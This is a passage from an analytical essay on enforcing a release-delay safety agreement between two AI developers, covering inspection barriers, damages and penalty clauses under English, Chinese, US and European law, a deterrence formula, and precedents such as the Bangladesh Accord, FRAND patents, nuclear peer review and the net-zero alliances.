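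| Rule | Does it block inspection? | Does it block testimony or documents? | Does it block the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, Data Security Law | No | Yes for foreign courts, without approval; unclear for arbitrators | No |
| Chinese state-secrets and espionage laws | Possibly all of it | Yes, for anything they cover | Not usually |
| US export controls | Foreign inspectors may need a licence | Controlled technical details may need a licence | No |
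| US Entity List | It limits what A can send B or B's inspectors | Controlled technical details need a licence | No, but it discourages signing |
| US Treasury sanctions | Yes, in practice | Largely | Yes |
| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Yes, for foreign inspectors | Not directly | No |
| China's draft controls | Weights and code may not leave; online testing probably can | Possibly, for technical files | No |

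### What a neutral inspector could solve

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. A and B can't create such a body by contract, but they can jointly hire one organisation to inspect them both. This would solve the problem of trade secrets, because neither developer would have to show its files to the other. It would also make A less dependent on discovery, because the inspector would collect the evidence before any dispute began.

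Being neutral doesn't give an inspector the right to enter China or to take out what it finds there. American regulators spent over a decade trying to inspect the auditors of Chinese companies that sold shares in New York, while Beijing objected on grounds that included state secrets. Congress threatened in a 2020 law to remove those companies from American exchanges. In 2022 the two governments made a deal, and American inspectors reviewed the auditors' papers in Hong Kong. B has less reason to ask Beijing for such a deal if it doesn't raise money in New York. Amodei notes that the governments have at least started to talk about AI incidents, and he welcomes a new hotline for reporting them.

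A cheaper arrangement is to have a Chinese team inspect B and an American team inspect A. Both teams would use the same tests, and a neutral organisation in Singapore would supervise them. Only a short certificate would cross the border. Because the certificate would go to A in the ordinary course of business, article 36 probably would not apply, although Chinese officials could treat the routine as a way round the law. The weak point is that B's inspectors would live under the government that wants B to succeed. Online tests run from Singapore would give A some check on their work.

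A and B could then make the certificate the thing that A has to prove:

> 12. A developer will not release a model for 180 days after giving it to the Evaluator, or offering it if a law prevents the handover, unless the Evaluator certifies that the model scored below 70 or passed the tests in Schedule 2.
> 13. The Evaluator will report the score within 14 days of receiving the model and everything it needs for the test.
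> 14. Each developer will keep its training records, and a copy of every model it releases, for five years. The Evaluator may inspect them where they are stored.
> 15. The Evaluator's findings about scores, dates and hidden abilities bind both developers, except in cases of fraud or obvious error.

Under these clauses, A only has to show that B released a model without a certificate, which it can do with a public announcement and a letter from the Evaluator. It no longer has to prove that B's model scored 70. English law, which governs the contract, supports clause 15. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), people who had sold their shares to the company Sherwood alleged a mistake in an accounting firm's figure that affected the price. The Court of Appeal held them to the figure because both sides had agreed to accept it and the accountants had done what the contract asked.

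Clause 12 also applies when a government forbids testing. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), English charterers had agreed to pay a freight rate in Barcelona that exceeded a new Spanish maximum, and the court refused to make them pay the excess. By the same principle, B would not have to admit inspectors if Chinese law forbade it, and A would not have to break an order like the one in June. But neither law would require a developer to release its model, so the wait would still apply. The drawback is that a harmless model might wait six months because nobody was allowed to test it, and A and B would find that delay harder to defend under competition law than one triggered by a dangerous score.

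## Work out what a breach would cost

Suppose the Evaluator confirms that it never certified B's model, and the arbitrators in Hong Kong find that B broke its promise. They can order B to withdraw the model, but none of the fifteen clauses sets the amount B would have to pay for the breach. B's lawyers will have estimated that amount before B released the model.

### Why A's loss is hard to prove

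If the contract doesn't set a sum for damages, a court awards enough money to put A where it would have been if B had waited. A has to show how many customers it lost, what they would have paid, and that they left because of the early release. B can reply that the customers were about to leave anyway, or that A lost them to a third developer. *Case Comment* (Nicholls, 2018) describes the same problem in suits against former employees who take customers with them, where the employee argues that those customers would have left as soon as he did, whatever he had promised.

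English courts will estimate such a loss but seldom replace it with something easier to measure. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), a woman sold her half of a company that supports young people leaving care, promised not to compete with it, and then ran a rival. The trial judge let the company claim what she would reasonably have paid for permission to compete. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to measure the company's actual financial loss. According to Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court delivers key judgment on the availability of Wrotham Park “negotiating*, the court held that neither the difficulty of the calculation nor the deliberate breach justified a different measure. So under English law, which governs A and B's contract, A probably can't claim B's profits from the early release.

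Chinese law would suit A better here. Rules from 2023 let a judge who can't work out the lost profit by the usual methods consider what the breaching party gained from the breach and how much it was at fault (CMS's *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part*).

Delaware law is also fairly generous to the injured party. In 2006 SIGA borrowed $3 million from PharmAthene and promised to negotiate a licence for its smallpox drug in good faith, on terms that included a $6 million fee. Then the drug did well in trials, and SIGA asked for $40 million or more up front and half the profits. *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc* (Seitz, 2015) upheld $113 million for lost profits, although the drug was unfinished at the time of the breach. PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it had lost something, but it could estimate the amount, and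 the court could resolve doubts about that amount against a company whose deliberate breach had caused them. SIGA's own valuations before the breach ran from $3 billion to $5.6 billion. In the domestic version, B's launch forecasts could be A's best evidence of its loss.

Two problems remain in every legal system. A can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, so B would argue that A should have released its own model the same week. A would have to persuade the arbitrators that releasing an uncleared model would not have been a reasonable way to limit its losses. The accident the agreement was meant to prevent would also mostly hurt other people, and A can't claim their losses.

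### Fixing the price in advance

A and B can avoid this argument by agreeing when they sign on a sum to be paid for a breach. Judges will enforce such a sum only within limits that differ by jurisdiction.

American courts generally ask whether the agreed sum was reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. They don't accept deterrence as a justification. If the court won't enforce the sum, A can recover only the loss it can prove.

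English courts do accept deterrence as a reason for fixing a sum. The leading decision is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis* (2015). Makdessi had sold control of the largest advertising group in the Middle East and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, he lost the last two instalments of the price under the contract and had to sell his remaining shares cheaply. Beavis owed £85 for overstaying by almost an hour in a car park with a two-hour limit. The court upheld both terms. A sum is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance. Cavendish's interest in Makdessi's loyalty went beyond any loss it could calculate, and the car park needed to keep spaces available. But nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side, as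 Estates Gazette notes.

A has that wider kind of interest. It gave up releasing early in exchange for B doing the same, and an accident with B's model could bring a crackdown on A as well. But CMS's *Supreme Court clarifies the position on penalty clauses* cautions that the interest in a plain damages clause rarely extends beyond compensation, so A would be safest with a sum close to the largest loss it could plausibly suffer.

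In *Cavendish*, the court treated Makdessi's lost instalments as an adjustment to the price, which the penalty rule doesn't cover. A and B might avoid the rule in a similar way by letting either developer release early for a fee. But an early release would then not be a breach, so no court would order B to stop.

In China, a judge or arbitrator can raise or reduce the sum agreed for a breach if one side asks, and a clause that forbids this has no effect. A sum more than 30% above the loss is usually excessive. *China Contract Damages*, by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, points out that the comparison is with the loss, not the value of the contract. 王 (2025), in *过分高于损失*, argues that a judge who cuts the sum should normally reduce it to between 100% and 130% of the loss.

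The exception for bad faith could matter more to A. *违约金调整的规则体系* (陈, 2024), written by an official of the Supreme People's Court, distinguishes bad faith from ordinary deliberate breach. A company that misjudges its business and stops repaying a loan acts deliberately, but a seller who resells promised goods to a second buyer for more money acts in bad faith, and judges generally refuse to reduce what that seller owes. B looks more like the seller because it released early to win A's customers.

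In the allied version, German law would favour A, because a judge can't reduce a penalty that a merchant promised in the course of business. A French judge can raise or lower the penalty even if neither party asks.

### Orders to stop

A would rather have the model off the market than be paid damages. Loss is hard to prove, which helps A here because it suggests that money isn't enough.

| Legal system | Will a court order B to stop? | What if B disobeys? |
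|---|---|---|
| United States | At the judge's discretion, if money is not enough | Fines for contempt, which can grow until B obeys |
| England | Usually, for a clear promise not to do something | Fines for contempt, and seizure of assets |
| Germany | Normally, since performance is A's right | Up to €250,000 per violation, or detention |
| France | Normally, unless it would cost B far more than it helps A | A penalty the judge sets, often per day |
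| China | Yes, unless it is impossible, unsuitable or too expensive, or A asks too late | Fines of up to 1 million yuan, and possible detention of managers |

The wording of the delay clause matters in England. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the court couldn't make the soprano Johanna Wagner sing at the theatre she had promised to sing for, but it stopped her from singing at a rival one because she had promised not to. "Will not release" is likewise a promise not to do something. English judges also grant temporary orders more easily than American judges do, since the claimant doesn't have to show that it will probably win, only that it has a serious case.

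Under the Chinese Civil Code, in China Justice Observer's translation, a party that pays an agreed sum for late performance must still perform. A and B should state this in their contract, or B could argue that paying the sum gave it the right to release.

No order helps if B publishes the model's weights, as several Chinese developers do with their own models, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them after B takes down the page. Only the threat of having to pay can work against that kind of release, by deterring B beforehand.

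### Money held by a neutral bank

To make that threat believable, each developer could deposit money with a bank in a third country. The bank would hold the money until the agreement ended, but if the arbitrators found that one developer had breached it, the bank would pay that developer's deposit to the other. A would no longer have to search for B's assets or go to a Chinese court.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a larger version, in which the United States hands over resources as a pledge that it won't misuse powerful AI, and finds that this would be hard to make work. If the money comes back on a fixed date, the government could wait until then to break the pledge. The amounts that are politically possible may be too small to change its choices. Whoever holds the money might destroy it, or a country with powerful AI might steal it back.

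The worry about the fixed date hardly applies to A and B, because a developer that waits 180 days has done what it promised. It would matter for an open-ended limit on the pace of development. The worry about size does apply to them, because a deposit has to be large compared with the value of the head start.

Large deposits are expensive, though. If a developer pays 10% a year for capital and the account earns 4%, locking up $6 billion costs it $360 million a year (the rates are invented). B or its investors may refuse. In the US–China version, B would also need the Chinese authorities to let the money leave the country.

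A court could also strike down the deposit. The English penalty rule applies to forfeited deposits, which must be reasonable as earnest money, a payment that shows the payer is serious. Chinese law caps earnest money at 20% of the contract's value, but a promise to wait has no price from which to calculate the cap. If a Chinese judge applied the cap, most of the $6 billion might not count as earnest money.

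Freezing the defendant's bank accounts is a cheaper way to improve A's chances of collecting. Chinese courts can freeze accounts up to the amount of the claim, and normally decide within five days, or 48 hours in urgent cases. A could apply to the mainland courts for a freeze because of the Hong Kong seat. Harris Sliwoski describes a factory that refused to return a client's moulds, then released them the day after a court froze its accounts. An agreed sum gives the court a figure for the freeze, though an inflated one may weaken the request.

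Clauses for all of this might read:

> 16. A developer that breaks clause 12 will pay the other developer 1/180 of $6 billion for each day that remained of the wait. The developers record in Schedule 4 how they reached this sum.
> 17. Payment does not entitle a developer to keep the model on release.
> 18. Each developer will keep $6 billion with the bank named in Schedule 5, which will pay it out only on the arbitrators' decision or on both developers' written instructions.

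The daily rate keeps the payment in proportion to how early B releases its model. A release on day 45 would cost B $4.5 billion and one on day 170 about $330 million, whereas a flat $6 billion for a release ten days early would look like punishment. One drawback of paying the money to a rival is that it resembles the payments among the Sichuan brick makers. A and B could send it to a safety research fund instead, but that would be harder to defend as compensation.

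### The test

Breaking the promise pays if

**G > p × v × c × D + L**

where

- G is what the developer gains by releasing early;
- p is the chance that the other side can prove the breach;
- v is the chance that the promise is then held valid;
- c is the share of the award that the winner collects;
- D is the award;
- L is everything the developer loses outside court, such as the trust of customers and partners.

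The figures are invented. B gains $4 billion by releasing on the first day of the wait, and the contract sets the payment at $6 billion, so B has to expect a two-in-three chance of paying to be deterred. In the earlier payoff example, a one-in-three chance was enough. The odds here also replace the earlier ones. "Permission" means permission from every government whose competition law applies.

| Version | p | v | c | Expected payment | L needed to deter B |
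|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, no permission | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | $0.84bn | $3.16bn |
| Domestic, with permission | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | $3.78bn | $0.22bn |
| Allied, with permission | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $2.92bn | $1.08bn |
| US–China, arbitration, no permission | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | $0.11bn | $3.89bn |
| US–China, permission and a neutral deposit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | $1.62bn | $2.38bn |
| US–China, permission, deposit and inspectors | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | $3.78bn | $0.22bn |

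The low v reflects the risk that competition law voids an unapproved clause. In the fourth row, p is low because evidence can't leave China, and c is low because A can't reach the assets.

No row reaches $4 billion, so on these figures the contract alone never deters B. The second and last rows come close, and adding a modest loss of business would deter B. In the fourth row, the law gives B almost no reason to comply, so the agreement depends almost entirely on L.

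Permission matters most because it limits what every other improvement can achieve. Even if A could prove every breach and collect every dollar, breaching an unapproved clause would cost B only $1.2 billion. A deposit without permission would raise the figure in the fourth row from $0.11 billion to $0.36 billion, which would hardly justify the cost of locking up the money.

The last row equals the second, although one agreement is between an American and a Chinese developer and the other may be between two companies in San Francisco. Nationality isn't in the formula, but it affects p, v and c. In principle the parties can offset each of these effects, but doing so requires Beijing and Washington to approve the same agreement, Beijing to admit inspectors, and a Chinese company to send $6 billion abroad. Two American developers need only Washington's approval.

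### What the figures assume

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. The test also assumes that B is indifferent to risk. A company that would go bankrupt if it had to pay $6 billion should be more careful than the average suggests, but an executive who expects to have left by then may be less careful.

A c of 1.0 for two American companies is optimistic too. By January 2015 SIGA owed PharmAthene a total of $194 million, according to JD Supra. SIGA had filed for bankruptcy, and in December 2015 FDAnews' *Court Upholds $113M Award to PharmAthene from Siga* questioned whether PharmAthene would get the money. SIGA finished paying in late 2016, ten years after the breach. Interest made up for much of the delay, but PharmAthene could easily have ended up with less.

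The result depends heavily on G, the value of the head start. If G is $3 billion instead of $4 billion, B is deterred in the second and last rows even without L, and nearly deterred in the allied version. If G is $10 billion, A would need an award of almost $16 billion even in the best rows. AI companies' sales have been growing fast, so a fixed sum that deters a breach in the year of signing may not deter one two years later. A and B could instead set the sum as a share of the breaching developer's annual revenue, which would grow with the value of the head start.

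The award may also be smaller than the amount in the contract. Suppose all of B's $4 billion came from A, and a judge cut the payment to 130% of A's loss. D would be $5.2 billion, and the best rows would fall to $3.28 billion. More generally, if A's loss is no larger than B's gain and the award can't exceed 130% of that loss, B waits only if its chance of paying is at least 77%, or if L is large. Few companies could be that sure of winning a lawsuit, even at home. English courts consider A's interest in the wait as well as its loss, which is the strongest reason to choose English law and to write that interest down.

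Treating G and p as fixed also works better for a short delay than for a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a five-year pause between the United States and China. Computing power would keep growing while both sides complied, so a side that cheated late in the pause would need less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. Inspectors would have less time to notice, which lowers p. Under A and B's contract, the model is already finished, and the head start B can gain shrinks every day.

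### What it costs to keep an unlawful promise

The test so far leaves out what waiting could cost B. If the agreement turns out to be illegal, B will owe customers more damages the longer it waits. In the earlier antitrust example, these came to $720 million for a full six months. If B sees an even chance of losing that case and expects it would then pay half of the damages, its expected cost is $180 million. If B has turnover of $30 billion and also sees a one-in-ten chance of a European fine at the maximum of 10% of turnover, that adds $300 million. By releasing on the first day, B would avoid most of this $480 million, so its real gain from breaking the promise would be nearer $4.5 billion than $4 billion.

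In the US–China version, customers would collect mainly from A, but they might also try to seize the deposits if the neutral bank were in New York. A and B should therefore choose a bank somewhere else.

B could do even better by being the first to report the agreement to the European Commission, as Daimler was in the diesel case. B would then keep its head start and avoid a fine, while A could still be fined despite having kept the agreement.

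## Compare industry agreements that crossed borders

The odds in the breach test are guesses, because nobody has tried to enforce a safety agreement between AI developers. But companies in other industries have made similar promises across borders, and some have kept them for decades. Clothing brands promised to make factories in Bangladesh safer, phone companies promised to license their patents, nuclear operators agreed to inspect each other, and banks and insurers pledged to cut the emissions they finance.

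### Clothing brands and factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, note that auditors had checked two of the factories inside shortly before, under a voluntary code. Three weeks after the collapse, clothing brands began signing a contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), each brand had to:

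- make its suppliers accept independent inspections and finish repairs by fixed deadlines;
- agree prices or other terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs;
- stop buying, after warnings, from a supplier that refused;
- pay up to $500,000 a year towards the programme.

A committee with equal numbers of union and company members, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, had 21 days to decide a dispute. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration. The winner could enforce the award in the brand's home courts, using the New York Convention where it applied.

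The union federations filed one case in July 2016 and another that October, against two brands whose names the arbitrators kept secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The three arbitrators were not in place until February 2017, and they confirmed in September 2017 that they could hear the claims. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

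The brand that settled in January agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers (IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018)). The repair money comes to about $13,000 per factory at most, while some experts had estimated the average cost of repairs at $500,000 or more. A factory usually has several customers, so no single brand owed the whole cost, but the sum is still small. The lawsuit may have done more to advance repairs. When the unions filed, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs. A year later, one factory had gone from about 50% of its repairs complete to more than 90%, though many others were still near 50%.

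Each case took 15 to 17 months to settle, more than twice the waiting period in A and B's contract. The delay was tolerable in Bangladesh because a fire door is still useful when it is installed a year late, but an order to withdraw a model is of little use after that long.

Overall, factories have repaired most of the hazards that inspectors found. In April 2018 the repair rate across all covered factories was 84%, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018). The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) puts it at 81% of about 156,000 hazards in June 2026, though inspectors found about 60,000 of those on later visits. Inspectors had verified only 13% of boiler repairs, partly because regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025.

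Factories left to the Bangladeshi government did much worse. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that of 754 such factories, only 14% had fixed more than half of their problems by February 2018. Some of that gap must come from differences between the factories themselves, since the government's programme covered those that did not supply the big foreign brands.

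In Bangladesh, factory owners who had lost customers challenged the Accord in court in 2018, and the government threatened to close the programme. The brands and unions agreed to hand daily operations to the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Factory owners sit on its board, and the unions' share of the votes fell from half to a third. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by three campaign groups, counts 24 factories expelled in 2021 and only five in the first ten months of 2024. Safer factories could explain the drop, but they don't explain the customs records as easily. At least 44 of the 57 factories expelled since the handover were still exporting more than 60 days later, 13 of them to brands that had signed the Accord.

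The contract bound brands in Stockholm and New York, but the inspectors worked in Dhaka and needed the Bangladeshi government's consent. A and B would likewise need the Chinese government's consent for inspections in Hangzhou, and that government cares far more about its AI companies than the Bangladeshi government did about any one garment factory.

Even so, brands have kept signing the agreement, now called the International Accord. It had 300 signatories from 26 countries in September 2026, up from about 40 at the start, and it also covers Pakistan.

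It resembles A and B's contract in having fixed duties, outside inspectors and arbitration. It differs in that unions could sue, and they had members in the buildings and did not compete with the brands. The aim was also easier to defend under competition law. An agreement among rival brands to stop buying from a factory is a joint boycott, which can be illegal, but the Justice Department had already cleared a related plan for university clothing in a 2011 business review letter. The brands were also withholding orders from dangerous factories rather than products from their customers.

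### Did fear of lawsuits keep American retailers out?

Most large American retailers refused to sign the Accord. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and others started the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which grew to 29 companies, all but one of them North American. It inspected factories to the same standards as the Accord. But its members were legally bound only to pay their fees, and the unions had no vote and no right to arbitration.

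Gap's chief executive told shareholders that signing the Bangladesh Accord could bring "unlimited legal liability", a risk he thought was bigger in the United States than in Europe, according to *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers' Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*, a New York Times article republished by the trade group FDRA. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agreed in part. American lawyers can bring class actions and take a share of the winnings as their fee, and a plaintiff who loses usually does not pay the other side's costs. Gap also said it would sign if the Accord replaced binding arbitration with public expulsion, which suggests that it objected more to being bound than to the repairs.

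There is also a good deal of evidence against Gap's explanation. Coffee pointed out that the Supreme Court had just made it much harder to sue in America over harm done abroad. The Accord also sent disputes to arbitrators. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and Abercrombie & Fitch signed it, although they are subject to the same courts as Gap (International Business Times' *Six Danish retailers sign Bangladeshi factory safety accord*). The retailers that stayed out also had other reasons. Walmart objected to giving outsiders a say in "governance and dispute resolution", and the head of the National Retail Federation complained about the unions' influence. H&M's sustainability manager, whose company was used to negotiating with unions, said the Accord's binding form "was not a big issue".

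In a later case, an injured worker and a widower sued Walmart, J.C. Penney and the Children's Place in Delaware over the Rana Plaza collapse. AP reported that the judge dismissed the suit because it was filed too late under Bangladeshi law and because the companies owed the workers no duty of care. None of the three had accepted duties under the Accord, so the ruling shows that staying out was legally safe but doesn't show whether signing would have been.

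Fear of lawsuits therefore probably explains part of the retailers' refusal, more so for Gap than for Walmart. An American AI developer has better grounds for this fear, because four customers sued over the AI slowdown within a week of Amodei's essay, while the retailers worried about a kind of lawsuit that might never come.

The Alliance's results are evidence against the view that only binding promises work. When it closed at the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had corrected 93% of the faults found and that it had dropped 178 factories for slow progress (New Age, *Alliance announces end of its tenure*, 2018). The Accord's correction rate was 84% in April 2018. The comparison is imperfect because the Alliance was reporting on itself and had fewer than half as many factories.

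Donaghey and Reinecke explain this partly by competition between the two schemes. The Accord had set a standard that journalists and campaigners could hold the Alliance to, so Walmart and Gap had to match much of it. Buyers also have a lot of power over suppliers, whether or not the buyers have a contract with each other. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) tested that power with 29 multinational buyers and 84 Bangladeshi factories. The buyers enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at randomly chosen factories, and those factories complied more and did better on measures of safety.

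A has no such power over B, because B does not sell to A. A large business customer or a cloud company could put pressure on B, but neither is a party to the contract. The Alliance also lasted only five years, and its members could leave at any time by paying a portion of their fees.

### Patent promises to a standards body

A phone needs thousands of patented inventions to connect to a 4G network. ETSI, the standards body in France that European phone companies use, asks the owners of essential patents to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise doesn't set a price. Patent owners make it to ETSI, but French law governs it and lets the intended beneficiaries of a promise enforce it, so phone makers can enforce it too.

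The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could have the same effect. If its members sign undertakings to the authority, rivals or customers might be able to sue over a breach, depending on the governing law. The companies should decide whether they want to allow such suits before they choose the wording.

English courts enforced the vague FRAND promise made to ETSI on worldwide terms. Unwired Planet, which had bought patents from Ericsson, sued Huawei in London. The trial judge held that two of the patents were valid and essential, that the FRAND promise was an enforceable contract, and that sensible companies in this position would agree on a worldwide licence rather than one for each country. If Huawei refused the licence, it would have to stop selling the infringing phones in Britain. This account comes from the law firm Bristows.

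Huawei appealed to the UK Supreme Court, which heard the case together with one that another patent owner, Conversant, had brought against Huawei and ZTE. Huawei and ZTE said the Conversant dispute belonged in China, where they made their phones and sold most of them. Britain accounted for only about 1% of Huawei's sales. In *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020), the judges unanimously rejected the appeals, partly because Chinese courts did not yet have the power to set worldwide terms (Bould and Cunningham, 2020). The court acknowledged that the trial judge had "gone further than other courts have done thus far" (Norton Rose Fulbright, *UK Supreme Court rules UK courts can set global FRAND rates*).

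The British court had power over only a small market, but it set the price of a worldwide licence without seizing anything in China. Huawei could have avoided the licence by leaving Britain, but it wanted to stay. A Chinese AI developer that wants American or European customers is open to similar pressure. A safety agreement would be harder to enforce this way, because a patent owner has a right to keep infringing phones out of Britain, whereas A can keep B's model out of a country only if B's promise to wait is valid there. The pressure also wouldn't work on a developer that sells only in China, because it has no foreign market to lose.

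Other courts soon responded with anti-suit injunctions, which order a company not to start or continue a case in another country. An American appeals court had already upheld one in 2012 that stopped Motorola from enforcing a German patent injunction against Microsoft. Two days after the *Unwired Planet* judgment, China's Supreme People's Court ordered Conversant not to enforce a judgment it had just won against Huawei in Germany. The fine for disobeying was 1 million yuan (about $145,000) a day, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). Within weeks, a court in Wuhan ordered the American patent owner InterDigital to drop its case against Xiaomi in Delhi. Judges in Delhi and Munich then ordered Xiaomi not to enforce the Wuhan order, and the companies settled in 2021.

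The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization in February 2022. A panel found that China had a policy of issuing such orders but rejected most of the EU's claims (JD Supra's *EU v China*). On 21 July 2025 arbitrators acting as an appeal body reversed much of the panel's decision. They held that WTO members must not frustrate other members' protection of intellectual property within their own territories, and that China's policy did so. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* (2025) expects the ruling to restrain British, German and American courts too. The South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the arbitrators departed from the settled interpretation of the treaty and left countries too little freedom to set their own policy. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries,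 which tend to value that freedom.

The ruling gives A very little protection. If a Chinese court ordered A to abandon its Hong Kong arbitration, A could not complain to the WTO, because only governments can. The treaty the arbitrators applied covers intellectual property, not promises to delay a product. The EU's case took almost three and a half years, and it reached an appeal only because China and the EU had both joined an arrangement that the United States has not joined.

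### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

After the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another accident might have ended the US nuclear industry. That December, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives hear them in front of each other at an annual meeting. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because each company's future depended on the worst operator.

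INPO cannot close a plant, but two other bodies give its opinions force. The companies' joint insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers its grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a reactor down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

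The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and every American plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Years of visits by INPO and the commission also failed to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

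After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War wanted something similar for the whole world, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Nearly every commercial nuclear plant belongs to it, including those in China and Russia, and foreign engineers review each one. No insurer or regulator enforces WANO's advice for all members, so a company that ignores a review risks little beyond embarrassment.

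WANO's figures also show fewer unplanned shutdowns since 1990, though again it is unclear whether WANO caused the decline. Membership did not prevent serious failures at the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The company admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years, and in 2011 a tsunami wrecked its poorly protected plant at Fukushima. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency plans and plant design, but it gained no power to punish anyone.

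AI developers share the nuclear operators' strongest motive for cooperating, which is that an accident at one company could bring a crackdown on them all. But AI developers compete with each other more directly than the operators did. In 1979 each American power company sold electricity in its own territory, so it could tell other companies about its mistakes without losing customers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also had little trouble with antitrust law because it never asked a company to sell less so that its rivals could keep up.

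The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would look more like WANO than INPO, unless insurers or a government gave its rulings some weight. WANO is still encouraging for the US–China version in one respect, because American, Chinese and Russian engineers have reviewed each other's plants for more than three decades, even when relations between their governments were very bad. But reactor operators seldom compete abroad, and their safety procedures are much less secret than a frontier model's training code.

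### Banks and insurers that promised to cut emissions

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations. Its members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, and each bank set its own interim targets. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Insurers and asset managers had similar alliances, but none of the alliances' promises created a contract that anyone could sue to enforce.

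The insurers' alliance broke up first. All eight founders were European, among them AXA, Allianz and Munich Re. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 American state attorneys general warned the members in a letter that their joint targets might break antitrust law. Most of the big members left within weeks, and the alliance closed in 2024. European regulators had not objected to anything the founders did, but the founders also sold insurance in the United States.

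In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output and citing their membership of climate groups as evidence. BlackRock left the net zero alliance for asset managers in January 2025, and the alliance suspended its work. That August a federal judge let most of the states' claims go ahead. When the alliance resumed in October, it no longer asked members to commit to net zero by 2050, and attributed the change to "jurisdictional realities" (Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025)).

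The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its largest American members in the weeks after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Canadian banks followed, and then HSBC, Barclays and others in Europe. The alliance loosened its rules, but banks kept leaving. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that the remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025 and left its guidance online for any bank to use.

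Antitrust law was only part of the cause. The departures followed an election that made climate promises politically risky, and some banks probably welcomed a reason to leave. But Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) also attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust suits. No court had ruled against any of the alliances, but members had to weigh the prospect of years of litigation against the small benefit of belonging.

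European and British regulators took a more permissive approach in their 2023 guidance on sustainability agreements, but that guidance could not protect a bank from a lawsuit in Texas. When companies operate in many countries, the strictest country's law limits their agreements in practice, even if most of the companies are based elsewhere.

The climate alliances are the closest of these precedents to an agreement on the pace of AI. Competitors agreed to limit profitable business to benefit people outside the industry, and opponents called this a restriction of output. AI developers are in much the same legal position as the banks unless Congress passes the exemption its members have proposed.

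Singapore's three largest banks said they would continue their own net-zero plans after the alliance closed. Each bank had set its own targets, so its promise could remain in place without the alliance.

### What made each one hold or fail

A lawful aim comes closest to being necessary for a cross-border agreement to succeed. The climate alliances failed largely because of doubts about whether their aims were lawful, and none of the agreements that lasted faced such doubts for long. But a lawful aim is not enough, since WANO has one and its advice is still easy to ignore.

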